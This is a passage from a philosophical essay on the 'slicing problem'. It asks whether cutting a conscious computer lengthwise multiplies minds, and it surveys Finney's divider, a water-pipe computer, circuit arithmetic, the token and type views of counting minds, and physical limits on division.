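# Whether physical limits on division bound the number of minds in a computer

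## How could one conscious computer be cut into many?

The slicing problem is a puzzle in the philosophy of mind about how to count minds. Suppose that a computer running the right program is conscious, and that someone can cut it lengthwise through every wire and switch so that each half still runs the program. After the cut there seem to be two conscious machines instead of one, although nobody has added any matter or code. A second round of cutting would make four, and a third would make eight. If matter could be divided forever, one ordinary computer could yield any number of minds, perhaps infinitely many. But matter may not be endlessly divisible, and it is also open to dispute whether the number of minds depends on how finely matter divides.

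*The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2022) gave the puzzle its name and presented a design for a computer made of water to show that the cut is possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already worked through a version with copper wire in *Quantity of experience* (2006). The idea came up earlier, in a 1998 argument on a mailing list.

### Finney's switchable divider

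In July 1998, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, were arguing about uploads, people whose minds run as software. Harvey Newstrom, an engineer, did not accept that switching off an upload is harmless if an identical copy keeps running. In the thread *Is an exact duplicate “me”?*, the programmer Hal Finney (1998) replied with a series of cases, each only slightly different from the one before. He asked whether it would kill an upload to pause the program briefly and then resume it, as time-sharing computers do constantly, and whether it would kill the upload to resume the program on a different machine. He then described a computer with two copies of every processor and memory element side by side, from which someone removes the spare set. In the last case, two separate computers run in perfect synchrony and someone turns one of them off for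 good. Newstrom answered that the doubled machine held two copies, and that either would tell the operator to kill the other.

So Finney moved the doubling inside the components. Finney's next post described a computer with double-thick wires and double-sized transistors, and a proposal to save money by shaving off half of each part without changing the logic. The post also added a divider that runs down the middle of every thick component and switches between conducting and insulating. Newstrom objected to the shaving but, after the two cleared up a misunderstanding, agreed that it would kill nobody. On 16 July, four days after first describing the divider, Finney set out the case in full in the thread *Is the original alive?* The two sides form one wide circuit when the divider conducts and two narrow circuits side by side when it insulates. The narrow circuits stay in step because they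 are electrically identical. Does flipping the divider turn one individual into two?

The electric fields push the electrons along the wires and never sideways, so no electron needs to cross the divider even when the divider conducts, though a few may drift over through thermal noise. Flipping the divider therefore leaves the electrons on the paths they would have taken anyway. This makes a plain yes uncomfortable, because a second person would come into existence without any change in how the machine's matter moves. The insulation could also rise smoothly from zero to perfect, and then one person would have to become two gradually.

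Newstrom (1998), replying in the same thread, still held that the machine splits, as a cell does when it duplicates its internal parts and divides. If the electrons never crossed the line, Newstrom argued, someone had already divided the circuits before Finney started. Newstrom also predicted that the two halves would soon differ, because they would have to take turns using the disk and the printer and would have different network addresses. That is a fair point about an office computer, but a designer can avoid the problem. Bostrom puts the mind and a simulated world for it into one program. Two deterministic machines that start this program from the same state, with no shared printer to make them differ, will go through the same sequence of states for as long as they run.

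Finney drew the opposite conclusion in a post of 13 July. He wrote that two instances of a person in perfect synchrony are no different from one, and that doubling the width of some wires could hardly turn one person into two. His instinct was that the question of "how many circuits" a machine contains has no well-defined answer. That November, he imagined 100 computers running the same conscious program in lockstep, with variable resistances joining every point in each circuit to the matching points in all the others. The computers are 100 separate machines at infinite resistance and one highly redundant machine at zero resistance. Finney thought it unreasonable to suppose that the mind splits at some objectively definable resistance in between.

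He was probably right that there is no sharp threshold, but the two ends can still differ, just as day differs from night though no particular second separates them. Someone who believes in one mind at zero resistance and 100 at infinite resistance can accept a range in between where the number is vague or, as Bostrom later proposed, fractional. A harder problem for this view is that very little has to change physically for the number of minds to change.

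### Why running a program might be enough

Finney and Newstrom both assumed that software can be conscious. The view behind that assumption is functionalism, which holds that a mental state's causal role makes it the kind of state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simple account of pain. On that account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. Some type of nerve activity may fill this role in humans. If something else filled it in a Martian made of silicon, a functionalist would say that the Martian was in pain too.

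Computationalism is the narrower view that the roles that matter are computational, so running the right computation is enough for a mind, whatever the machine is made of. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) traces much confusion in the literature to conflating this view with functionalism. The slicing problem is a challenge to computationalism. A functionalist who thinks that the causal role of pain involves something no computation captures, such as a particular chemistry, has no reason to expect a sliced computer to feel anything.

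For a computationalist, whether a slice of a conscious computer is also conscious depends on whether the slice still runs the program. Chalmers (2012) argues in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* that a physical system runs, or implements, a computation when the causal structure of the system mirrors the formal structure of the computation. For example, suppose a computation has two states, ON and OFF, and one input, PRESS, which swaps them. A lamp implements it if its many possible physical states sort into two groups, such that pressing the button reliably takes the lamp from either group into the other. In general, a computation is a table of rules of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), which means that state S with input I leads to state S′ and output O′. To implement the computation, a physical system needs a mapping f from its own states, inputs and outputs to those in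 the table. For every rule, whenever the system is in a state s with f(s) = S and receives an input i with f(i) = I, this must reliably cause a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and an output o′ with f(o′) = O′.

"Every rule" includes the rules that never come into play. It must be true that the lamp would switch if someone pressed the button, even if nobody does. Chalmers uses this requirement to argue against the suggestion that a rock or a wall implements every program because its atoms happen to pass through a suitable series of states. Passing through those states by chance does not make it true that the rock or wall would have followed the program's rules in other circumstances.

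For a machine with many parts, Chalmers replaces the single state S with a list of substates, and a natural requirement is that each substate correspond to a distinct physical region. The cut must therefore run lengthwise, leaving some of each component on both sides. A cut across the computer would leave the processor in one piece and the memory in the other, so neither piece would contain a region for every substate. Most of the trouble with slicing arises because the definition determines whether a system implements a given computation, but not how many times it does so.

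Chalmers also argues that mental properties survive this sort of treatment. He calls a property an organizational invariant if it stays the same under any change that preserves the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts. Such changes include moving, stretching or shrinking the system, and swapping a small part for another that does the same job. Flying is not an organizational invariant, since an aeroplane on the ground can keep its causal pattern. Chalmers thinks that conscious experience is one. If it were not, a brain and its silicon counterpart could have different experiences. Somewhere in the series of machines between them, two would then differ in experience despite differing in less than a tenth of their parts. If we installed both versions of that tenth in one head with a switch between them, flipping the switch back and forth would change the person's experience from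 red to blue and back. Everything the person thinks, says and is disposed to do would stay exactly the same, so the person could never notice. Chalmers takes this to be absurd. A critic may answer that an unnoticed change of experience is strange but not impossible, so the argument is not a proof. If it does work, it covers thin computers as well as silicon brains, because making every part of a machine half as thick is one way of shrinking it.

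*From cacophony to hierarchy* describes computationalism as probably the dominant view among computer scientists, but *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) argues that machines with human computational abilities and apparently no consciousness have cast doubt on it. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, calls it promising but highly debated. Comșa also recalls the philosopher Ned Block's older objection that, if computationalism were true, a nation of people passing messages in the pattern of a brain's neurons should itself feel pain and pleasure. Slicing is a similar objection, which Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, list among 14 challenges to the idea that a digital machine could be conscious.

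### A computer that a sheet can cut in two

Finney asked readers to imagine the divided circuit but did not say how anyone would build it. Someone could object that a real cut would require so much disassembly and rewiring that the rewiring might be what creates the second mind. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy try to answer this objection with a machine designed so that a single sheet can divide every part.

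Their computer uses water pipes instead of wires. A stream of water in a pipe stands for 1, and a dry pipe stands for 0. The computer needs gates that combine two streams into one according to a rule. In the AND gate, the two input pipes send their streams towards each other. If both streams are running, they collide, and the water gathers in a cup around the output pipe. A lone stream flows past the cup and leaves through a drain. Water therefore reaches the output only when both inputs are 1. A further mechanism siphons off the excess so that the output stream is no larger than either input stream. The XOR gate, which should give 1 when exactly one input is 1, is the same device with the drain and the output exchanged, so colliding streams go down the drain and a lone stream reaches the output.

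From these Gómez-Emilsson and Percy build a NAND gate, which gives 1 unless both inputs are 1. The two inputs pass through an AND gate, and the result enters an XOR gate together with a stream that never stops:

NAND(a, b) = XOR(1, AND(a, b))

| a | b | AND(a, b) | XOR of 1 with that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

NAND is a universal gate, which means that enough copies of it can form a circuit for any function from strings of 0s and 1s to strings of 0s and 1s. A computer also needs a clock to keep its steps in order. The clock could be a motor-driven valve on the swimming pool that feeds the pipes. It could also run on water alone, using a Pythagorean cup, which fills steadily and empties itself at regular intervals. The computer would be gigantic and would often make errors, so it would need error correction of the kind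 that ordinary computers and telephone networks already use. Within the limits of its memory, it could run any program that a laptop can.

The machine is easy to cut because its gates do not use the third dimension. A flat drawing can show everything that matters about how the streams meet, and the depth of the pipes only makes the streams thicker. (Pipes in a strictly flat machine cannot pass over one another, but three XOR gates can swap two neighbouring signals a and b within the plane: the first computes a XOR b, and combining that result with a gives b, while combining it with b gives a.) Gómez-Emilsson and Percy cut a slit at the edge of each pipe and gate and another down the middle of the pool. A thin, rigid sheet sits in the slit, and a button marked "slice/unslice" pushes it into the water or pulls it out. The sheet lies along the direction of flow, so it divides each stream into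 a front stream and a back stream without blocking the water. Each of the two is about half as thick as the original and still stands for 1.

If someone drips food colouring into the front half of the machine, the colour spreads through that half and the water at the back stays clear. This proves that no water crosses the sheet, a degree of separation that Finney's conducting divider could not offer. Separate computation also requires counterfactual independence, which means that each half would compute on its own input if the inputs differed. Normally the halves do the same thing because they have the same inputs. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy illustrate this independence at a single AND gate. Green water enters in front of the sheet through only one input and runs into its part of the drain, so the front output reads 0. Blue water enters behind the sheet through both inputs and the streams collide,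 so the back output reads 1. Without the sheet, the halves lack this independence because water from either side can mix into the other.

### The same cut through an electrical circuit

Like the water computer, a circuit made of ordinary electrical parts can be sliced. *Weighting the probability of being a mind*, an online post by the pseudonymous writer yttrium, gives directions for cutting such a circuit when its power supply is outside it. The resistors are solid cylinders with a wire coming out of each end along the axis, and the cut follows a plane that contains the axis. The capacitors, which store charge on a pair of facing plates, are cut along a plane that contains both of their wires. The transistors have the same cross-section all the way through, and the cut runs parallel to it.

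The effect on each part follows from basic physics. A resistor of length L and cross-sectional area A, made of material with resistivity ρ, has resistance R = ρL/A, so halving the area doubles the resistance. A capacitor with plate area A, a gap d and an insulator of permittivity ε has capacitance C = εA/d, so halving the plate area halves the capacitance. A transistor of half the width carries half the current at the same voltages.

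Suppose that a 5-volt supply charges a capacitor of 1 microfarad (µF) through a resistor of 1 kilohm (kΩ), and that a transistor switches when the capacitor reaches 2.5 volts. When the supply comes on, a current of 5 V ÷ 1 kΩ = 5 milliamps (mA) flows. The voltage on the capacitor after a time t is 5 × (1 − e^(−t/RC)). It depends on the resistance and the capacitance only through their product RC, here one millisecond, and it reaches 2.5 volts after 0.69 milliseconds. In each half of the sliced circuit the resistance is 2 kΩ and the capacitance is 0.5 µF. The product is still one millisecond, so both transistors switch at the moment when the original would have switched. The current in each half is 2.5 mA, and the two halves together draw the 5 mA that the supply delivered before. Further cuts continue the pattern:

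| Rounds of cutting | Circuits | Resistance of each | Capacitance of each | Starting current in each | Time to reach 2.5 V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 kΩ | 1 µF | 5 mA | 0.69 ms |
| 1 | 2 | 2 kΩ | 0.5 µF | 2.5 mA | 0.69 ms |
| 2 | 4 | 4 kΩ | 0.25 µF | 1.25 mA | 0.69 ms |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 kΩ | about 0.001 µF | about 0.005 mA | 0.69 ms |

The same holds for a circuit of any size. At every junction, the currents flowing in must equal the currents flowing out. If 5 mA used to flow in and split into 3 mA and 2 mA, then after the cut each half has 2.5 mA flowing in and splitting into 1.5 mA and 1 mA. Every junction still balances at the old voltages, so the voltages don't change. Since a digital computer represents its 0s and 1s by voltages, each half goes through the same states that the whole machine would have gone through. The two parts need not be equal. A cut that leaves 30%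 of each component on one side and 70% on the other works just as well, because resistance rises by the same factor that capacitance falls, so RC stays the same. But the proportion must be the same in every component. Otherwise RC would change from place to place, and the two parts would fall out of step with the original and with each other.

Finney's claim about the electrons also follows from this arithmetic. If the two sides of every component are at the same voltage at the same time, no current flows between them, so an insulator placed there has no current to block.

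### The argument in four premises

With the machinery in place, the argument for many minds needs four premises.

1. Running a certain computation is sufficient for having a mind, whatever the system consists of.
2. When someone slices a computer that runs this computation, each slice runs it too.
3. Separate runs of the computation are separate minds.
4. It is always possible to slice a slice again.

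The first premise is computationalism. Bostrom assumes only a weak form of it, that a powerful enough computer running a suitable program would in fact have experiences, and leaves open whether this is necessarily true. The water gates and the electrical circuit support the second premise, at least for slices thick enough to behave as the equations require. The third premise is the token view, which holds that each run of a conscious computation is a separate mind. The rival type view holds that identical runs together make up one mind.

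Before any cutting, there is one computer with one mind. Each round of cutting divides every slice in two. By premise 2, each new slice runs the computation, and by premises 1 and 3, each has its own mind. The number of minds therefore doubles with every round, reaching 2ⁿ after n rounds. Ten rounds give 1,024 minds, and 33 give about 8.6 billion, more than the number of people now alive. If the original computer weighed a kilogram, each slice after 33 rounds would weigh a little over a tenth of a microgram.

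Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call a procedure of this kind a consciousness-multiplying exploit, meaning a simple operation that increases the number of identical conscious beings in a system without changing its mass. The water computer has to contain the sheet and its slits beforehand, so it is bulkier than a plain machine running the same program. But pressing a button then creates another mind with a rich inner life, and pressing it again merges the two. They expect this to conflict with the intuition that the amount of experience should bear some relation to the amount of matter that produces it. The exploit also has awkward ethical results for anyone who counts conscious beings. Pressing the button while the mind is suffering doubles the number of sufferers, and pulling the sheet out when the minds are happy seems uncomfortably like killing someone, although anaesthetists also interrupt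 consciousness every day and few people object. None of this refutes the premises. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge that a theorist can accept the exploit, but they claim that computationalists owe some response.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's argument also applies outside computationalism. Integrated information theory measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ, which depends on how tightly cause and effect bind the parts of a system together. The theory typically doesn't specify what the system must be made of, so a suitable grid of water gates would have some Φ. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reason that slicing the grid produces two causally separate grids, each with as much Φ as the original.

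Under the first three premises, one successful cut yields two minds, and further successful cuts yield more. These premises alone cannot yield infinitely many, because if the cutting has to stop after k rounds, the total stops at 2ᵏ. Only premise 4 removes this limit. With it, enough rounds will exceed any finite number of minds, though the number after any given round is still finite. Reaching an actual infinity requires completing an endless series of cuts, and the order of the cuts then matters. If every slice is halved in every round, all the thicknesses shrink towards zero, and at the end of the series no slice has any thickness left to run a program. A better method is to cut the computer in half, set one half aside, cut the other in half, set one of those pieces aside, and so on. This produces infinitely many pieces, with thicknesses of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the original. Every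 piece is thicker than zero, and together they add up to one computer. Both methods assume that matter can be divided without limit.

The replies reject different premises. Biological naturalists, who hold that only the right kind of living system can be conscious, reject premise 1, and with it the whole argument. So do those who identify consciousness with a physical field, an option that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy find promising because cutting a field in two leaves less of it on each side. Others argue that noise and quantum effects in very thin components make premise 2 false for the thinnest slices, since a slice that makes too many errors no longer runs the program. Defenders of the type view reject premise 3. Finney suspects that there is no fact about how many circuits a machine contains, which would also undermine premise 3, because that premise assumes that runs come in definite numbers.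 Premise 4 faces the objection that matter consists of particles.

Other replies challenge assumptions that are not on the list. Campero and colleagues ask whether the insulator is needed, since the top half of every wire already carries the same pattern as the bottom half. If it is not, the mistake was to assume that the uncut computer held only one mind. The opposite view is that a division nobody has physically made is only a way of describing the machine. On that view, no one can use premise 4 to get new minds by drawing lines where the matter cannot be cut. Some would still try to reach the infinite conclusion after premise 4 has failed, by looking for infinitely many minds inside particles that cannot be cut. And yttrium would stop counting minds and instead weight each one by the amount of matter that computes it, so that slicing a computer leaves the total unchanged.

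## Are two identical halves two minds or one?

Defenders of the type view reject the third premise of the argument for many minds. They hold that slices running the same program on the same inputs make up one mind, whether there are a thousand slices or infinitely many. On this view, no cut adds a mind, so it makes no difference whether the cutting has to stop at the width of an atom.

Bostrom calls the token view Duplication and the type view Unification. Under Duplication, two brains in the same state down to the last atom have two experiences that feel exactly alike, while under Unification they share one. Bostrom separates this question from that of personal identity, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two people might share a single one. He argues that the question can't be merely verbal because the answer affects what we ought to do and believe,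 though a physicalist may feel that nothing is left to ask once we have described the two brains physically.

### Copied pain and distant galaxies

Under Duplication, copying a brain in severe pain would add a second severe pain, which is a strong reason not to do it. Under Unification, the copy would add no pain, so any objection to making it would need another reason. Torturing a person would likewise add no pain under Unification if their brain ended up in a state that another brain was already in. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that such a coincidence could excuse the torturer.

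Bostrom notes that the cosmological data favour a universe with infinitely many galaxies. Random processes have some tiny chance of assembling a human brain in any given state, so in such a universe every possible brain state would occur somewhere. Under Unification, every possible human experience would therefore already exist, and nobody could cause a new pain or pleasure. Bostrom thinks it much more plausible that we can influence what experiences there are, so he accepts Duplication.

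Bruno (2008), replying to a mailing-list post about the paper, called this wishful thinking and suggested that ethics survives even if all histories happen, because some are rarer than others. The complaint is partly fair, because a view can have unwelcome consequences and still be true. Duplication also has a problem with infinity. If infinitely many brains are already in a certain kind of pain, a believer in Duplication can say that the torturer caused this particular pain, but not that the torturer raised the total. Both sides seem to need something finer than a count, such as a measure of how common each experience is.

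Bostrom's next argument is about evidence. The cosmic background radiation, a faint glow left over from the early universe, has a temperature of about 2.7 K (degrees above absolute zero). In an infinite universe, some observers will read 3.1 K, because their instruments fail or because chance has put their brains into the state of someone reading 3.1 K. We can still trust our reading of 2.7 K because such observers are rare, whereas readings of 2.7 K would be rare if the true temperature were 3.1 K.

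Unification removes this difference, because each exact experience then exists only once, however many brains have it. Suppose there are 1,000 distinguishable experiences of reading 2.7 K and 1,000 of reading 3.1 K, and that one observer in a million gets the wrong reading. If we count every observer separately, 99.9999% of the experiences match the true temperature. But if we count each exact experience once, there are 1,000 of each kind whatever the true temperature is, so half of them are wrong and our own reading is no evidence of the true temperature. Having more possible experiences of reading 2.7 K would not help, because, as Bostrom points out, there would be just as many more of them if the true temperature were 3.1 K.

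This is probably Bostrom's best argument, because everyone who learns from measurements relies on what it defends. A type theorist could answer that each experience should be weighted by how often it occurs. That would let measurements still count as evidence, but only by making the number of runs matter, as a weight instead of a count of minds.

Bostrom also appeals to direct intuition. If Unification is true, your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, because its next states have already occurred in some distant galaxy. That would be odd, but a type theorist can reject this description, because it assumes that an experience belongs only to the first brain to enter the state. A type theorist can say instead that the experience occurs in both brains, so you go on feeling things at 10:34 just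 as before. Whether you add a pain to the world when you prick your finger would still depend on distant galaxies. That is strange too, but it is the same objection as in the argument from the infinite universe.

### Minds that match for a while

Two other arguments for the token view start from the fact that minds last through time. Monton and Goldberg (2006), in *The problem of the many minds*, describe two people, Fred and Ralph, who for a while happen to have exactly the same daydream about a deserted tropical island and are conscious of nothing else. Everyone agrees that they have two minds before and after the daydream. It seems wrong to say that one mind disappears while the daydreams match and comes back afterward.

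Fred and Ralph do not match closely enough for this example to test the type view. If someone interrupted their daydreams to ask their names, Fred would say "Fred" and Ralph would say "Ralph". On Chalmers's definition, which computation a system implements depends partly on what it would do in other circumstances. So the two brains are carrying out different computations even while Fred and Ralph imagine the same palm trees, and a type theorist can count two minds throughout. To test the type view, Fred and Ralph would need the same memories and habits, and would have to give the same name when asked. But then the two sides would no longer agree from the start that there were two minds before the daydream began.

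In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2004) considers two systems, A and A*, that have always gone through perfectly matching states. Suppose they would make up one mind if they went on matching forever. The number of minds that exist today cannot depend on what happens tomorrow, so A and A* are one mind today even if they will diverge tomorrow. Now suppose they do diverge. Tomorrow's A is the same mind as today's A, which is the same mind as today's A*, which is the same mind as tomorrow's A*. Tomorrow's A and tomorrow's A* are therefore the same mind even though they are thinking different things, which Pruss takes to be absurd.

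The argument is valid, but slicing a computer creates the same difficulty for a token theorist. The mind in the uncut computer continues equally into the front and back halves. If that made it the same mind as the one in each half, the front and back minds would be the same mind, but the token theorist says they are two. So the token theorist has to deny that a mind stays the same mind when it splits. A type theorist can deny this too, and say that one mind becomes two when A and A* diverge.

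Pruss also objects to merging the two systems because they can mean different things by the same words. If A and A* are in different places, they mean different places by "here". If one of them lives among water and the other among a different liquid that looks and behaves like water, they mean different things by "water". These are good reasons to count two thinkers in two real environments. They are weaker reasons to count two minds in slices of Bostrom's computer, where the program includes the mind's whole world and "here" presumably refers to a place in the simulation.

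### Zuboff's exchange of brains

The only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom could find was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. *One Self* (Zuboff 1990) traces the idea to 1961, when a friend told Zuboff that Soviet scientists had tried to exchange the brains of dogs. Zuboff imagined a mad scientist who removes your brain and lays it at one end of an operating table, with an exact duplicate at the other end. Electrodes feed both brains the signals that yours would have received from your body, so you notice nothing.

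The scientist now swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other one, so quickly that the activity in both brains carries on undisturbed. Surely you have not moved to the other end of the table along with that quarter, or become one-quarter somebody else. The scientist then swaps the other three quarters one at a time. Each swap is just like the first, so you should still be where you started. But all the matter of your original brain is now at the other end of the table. If the scientist had exchanged the two whole brains at once, the final arrangement would have been the same, and we would have said that you had moved. Zuboff did not believe that the way the brains were exchanged could decide where you are, and concluded that there had only ever been one experience and one subject, present in both brains.

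Zuboff compares an experience to a novel. A bookshop with two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* has only one novel by that name and one character named Huckleberry Finn. Cutting both copies down the spine and exchanging their first halves, as Zuboff has done in front of audiences, changes the copies but not the novel. The novel stays in the shop as long as one copy does.

Bostrom answers that exchanging the brains does not threaten Duplication, because at every stage there is a working brain at each end of the table, and each has its own experience. We can say that the brains have changed places or that they have stayed put and exchanged matter, and there are two experiences either way. This seems right, since Zuboff's puzzle is about which of the two minds is yours. Similarly, if two shipyards exchanged the planks of two identical ships one by one, people might argue about which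 ship was which, but nobody would conclude that there had only ever been one ship.

About twenty years later, Zuboff added an argument from probability. On the ordinary view, you exist only because particular matter came together in a particular pattern, which was enormously unlikely. If any matter in that pattern would have been you, your existence required much less luck. Zuboff illustrates this with two aunts, one of whom has phoned the bookshop. Your mother would have woken you only if the aunt had found *Huckleberry Finn*. Bella would have asked for any copy in the shop, while shy Tilly would have asked only whether the book nearest the phone was *Huckleberry Finn*. You are awake, so Bella probably phoned. Even if this reasoning is sound, it concerns who you are, not how many experiences there are. As Bostrom says, one person might have two identical experiences at once.

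Zuboff's final view goes well beyond the type view. He supposes that one of the two brains now feels a jab in the back while the other hears a pleasant voice, and argues that the same subject has both experiences. He concludes that all conscious beings are one person. On that view, slicing a computer adds no subject, even if the slices later have quite different experiences.

In *Replication Ethics* (2017), the physicist Adrian Kent offers an argument for the type view that is closer to computationalism. Kent reasons that if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, then facts about the hardware, including how many times the process is running, should not affect the experience. Kent adds that it is hard to say what a single run is, because a computer executing one program might equally well be several computers in parallel if we mentally subdivide each wire. An online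 post, *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, uses the name Ignore-Copies for the view that the number of physical copies is not well defined and therefore cannot matter.

Neither point settles the matter. The hardware might have no influence on what an experience is like and still determine how many experiences there are, just as two coins from the same mould are alike but are still two coins. And the number of runs may be unclear inside a thick wire but clear for two laptops in different cities. Still, Kent's argument raises a problem for computationalists, who need to explain why a second machine should matter if nothing about a machine matters except the program it runs.

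Kent also argues that merging runs in different places makes it hard to avoid merging runs at different times. If a type theorist merged only runs that no signal could link, two copies would share one set of experiences while they were too far apart for light to have passed between them. The experiences would split in two once light from one copy could reach the other, and would join again if the copies moved far enough apart. A simpler view is that running the same program again next year adds no experience either.

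### What happens when the slices stop matching

In practice, something will eventually disturb one of the identical slices, and a type theorist then has to say how different two runs must be before they count as two minds. (*On building Omelas for shrimp* raises the same problem in a forum debate when it asks how anyone would define a unique computation.) Gómez-Emilsson and Percy see three possible answers, and argue that each either brings back the sudden multiplication of minds or makes the boundaries between minds unclear.

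The strictest answer is that any difference makes a new mind. Someone could then slice the water computer many times and disturb each slice slightly differently. Suppose the program shows its mind a row of ten small dots in a corner of the visual field, each light or dark. Ten dots have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, which is also the number of slices after ten rounds of cutting. If every slice shows a different pattern, there are 1,024 different experiences and so 1,024 minds. In general, only n dots are needed to tell apart the 2ⁿ slices that n rounds produce. Slicing therefore multiplies minds again, which the type view was supposed to prevent. Physical limits also matter again, because the number of minds depends on how many working slices there can be.

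The type view still has one advantage, which is that a type theorist can reject the infinite conclusion without knowing anything about atoms. A computer with M bits of memory can be in at most 2^M different states. If it is deterministic and gets no input, its starting state fixes everything it will ever do, so there are at most 2^M different runs. This number is enormous for any computer that might be conscious, but it is finite. Even if matter were endlessly divisible and someone completed an infinite series of cuts, the infinitely many slices could have only finitely many different experiences between them.

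Another answer is that minds separate gradually. Two identical halves have one mind between them, and as one half changes, it contributes a growing fraction of a second mind. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy object that if the two halves differ, each is a slightly altered version of the other, so nothing determines which one contributes the extra fraction. But perhaps the fraction doesn't have to come from one half in particular. Two partly overlapping circles of the same size cover more area than one, and we can measure that area without assigning the extra to either circle.

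Their other objection is more serious. Suppose the halves differ only in the parts of the program that handle vision. Does the original mind now have some additional visual experience, or is there a second mind with nothing of its own except a bit of vision? Ordinary experience seems to belong to one subject with definite limits, and it is hard to imagine being partly separate from someone else. Bostrom accepts fractional quantities of experience in unreliable or partly duplicated machines, but he derives them from Duplication.

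Gradual separation is easier to make sense of for the value of lives than for the number of minds. Kent imagines running a simulated life twice, with a small glitch in the second run that briefly changes the shade of one point in the visual field. If a perfect repeat adds no value, then a repeat with such a trivial difference can add very little. To make this precise, Kent supposes a distance d(L, L′) between any two lives L and L′ and a value V(L) for each life, such that

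if d(L, L′) < ε, then |V(L) − V(L′)| < δ(ε),

where δ(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does. So lives that are close together have nearly the same value. A further rule would give the combined value of many lives, and would add little for a life that closely resembles one already counted. Nobody knows how to define the distance, and Kent worries about where it would lead. One worker ant's life may be very close to another's, and perhaps one sheep's life is too. If the space of possible lives is compact, which roughly means that finitely many samples can come as close as we like to every life in it, then a large enough population must contain near-duplicates, humans included.

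The last answer is that a new mind appears only when the differences pass a threshold. This only moves the sudden multiplication to a different place. If the threshold is 100 dots, then changing the hundredth dot creates a mind, and changing it back removes one. A threshold also causes a logical problem that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy do not mention. A machine with a longer row of dots could have three slices with 0, 60 and 120 dark dots, where the 60 are among the 120. The slices with 0 and 60 differ by less than 100 dots, so they are the same mind, and so are the slices with 60 and 120. But the slices with 0 and 120 differ by more than 100, so they are two minds. That is impossible, because if two slices are each the same mind as a third, they are the same mind as each other. The type theorist could use fixed groups instead, so that 0 to 99 dark dots make one mind and 100 to 199 another.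 But then slices with 99 and 100 dark dots would be two minds, while slices with 0 and 99 would be one.

### How much of the case for two minds is ethical?

The type view also has strange implications for suffering. In an example from Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, Alice, Bob and Carol are all suffering, and their mental states are very similar but not identical. On the type view, nudging the three states until they are identical would leave one sufferer instead of three. It might even be worth making one of them suffer more to achieve this. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a pain of 6 on some scale and Carol has a pain of 2, for a total of 14. If all three states become identical with a pain of 6, only one mind remains, and the total falls to 6. A utilitarian who accepts the type view and adds up pain across minds should approve, even though the only change from Carol's perspective is that the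 pain has tripled.

Most people will find this at least as hard to accept as the harmless copying of a brain in pain. But both are arguments about what we ought to do, and it is not obvious that we can infer from them how many experiences there are. Kent compares simulating the future life of one dying 21-year-old N times with simulating the lives of N different people once each. He takes seriously the view that repeating a life adds nothing to its value, and points out that someone can consistently hold this view while believing that every repeat is a distinct life with its own experiences. So a judgement about the value of experiences need not settle how many there are.

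Kent would also be glad of an extra year of simulated life, but hardly more glad to learn that the same year would be run again elsewhere. The case of the brain in pain suggests the opposite, since few people would be indifferent to a second run of the same torture. Perhaps we want good lives to be varied but don't care whether torture is. If so, our reactions to these cases depend on more than how many experiences we think there are.

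As a partial answer, Bostrom suggests that the meaning of Duplication might lie partly in its implications for ethics and evidence. If so, nobody can settle the number of experiences before asking whether it matters. But then choosing between the two views is partly choosing how to treat copies, and two people who agreed on every physical fact could disagree about the number of minds because they had different values.

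Most of the case for the token view seems to rest on ethics and the argument about evidence. The arguments from distant galaxies, Fred and Ralph, and later divergence are more purely metaphysical, and a type theorist has a reasonable reply to each. The remaining metaphysical support is a presumption about how to count. If the same pattern of flames burns in two fireplaces, there are two fires. An experience also happens at a particular time, in a particular brain or machine, so it is natural to count experiences as we count fires and not as we count novels, where two copies are one novel. A computationalist can object that this makes the number of minds depend on something other than the program. But without an argument that experiences are more like novels, there is good reason to count two computers on either side of a sheet as two minds.

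## How far could the cutting go before atoms and electrons stop it?

If the two halves of a sliced computer are two minds, the number of minds depends on how many times someone can repeat the cut. Premise 4 of the argument for many minds is that any slice can be sliced again. An obvious reply is that matter is made of particles, so the cutting has to stop. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy briefly acknowledge a "miniaturization limit", which for their machine depends on how practical it is to move liquid through very thin pipes. They do not calculate the limit, but a rough estimate is easy.

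### Counting the particles

Suppose that a computer contains N particles and that no slice can run the program with fewer than m. The slices are disjoint, meaning that they share no matter, so k slices contain at least k × m particles between them. That cannot be more than N, so

k ≤ N/m.

Each round of halving doubles the number of slices. If the computer contains N particles and each slice needs at least m of them, the number of rounds n must satisfy 2ⁿ ≤ N/m, or n ≤ log₂(N/m). Whatever the exact value of m, the number of slices is finite as long as N is finite and every slice needs at least one particle.

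A kilogram of silicon contains about 2.1 × 10²⁵ atoms. If the program needs 100 billion switches and each switch needs at least 100 atoms, a slice needs 10¹³ atoms, and the kilogram could supply at most about 2 trillion slices. The real limit is far lower, because that figure assumes atoms from anywhere in the machine can go to any slice. A lengthwise cut has to leave some of every component in every slice, so spare atoms in the casing can't make up for a shortage in a wire. If component i contains Nᵢ particles and each slice of it needs at least mᵢ of them to work, the number of slices, k, cannot exceed the smallest of the ratios Nᵢ/mᵢ.

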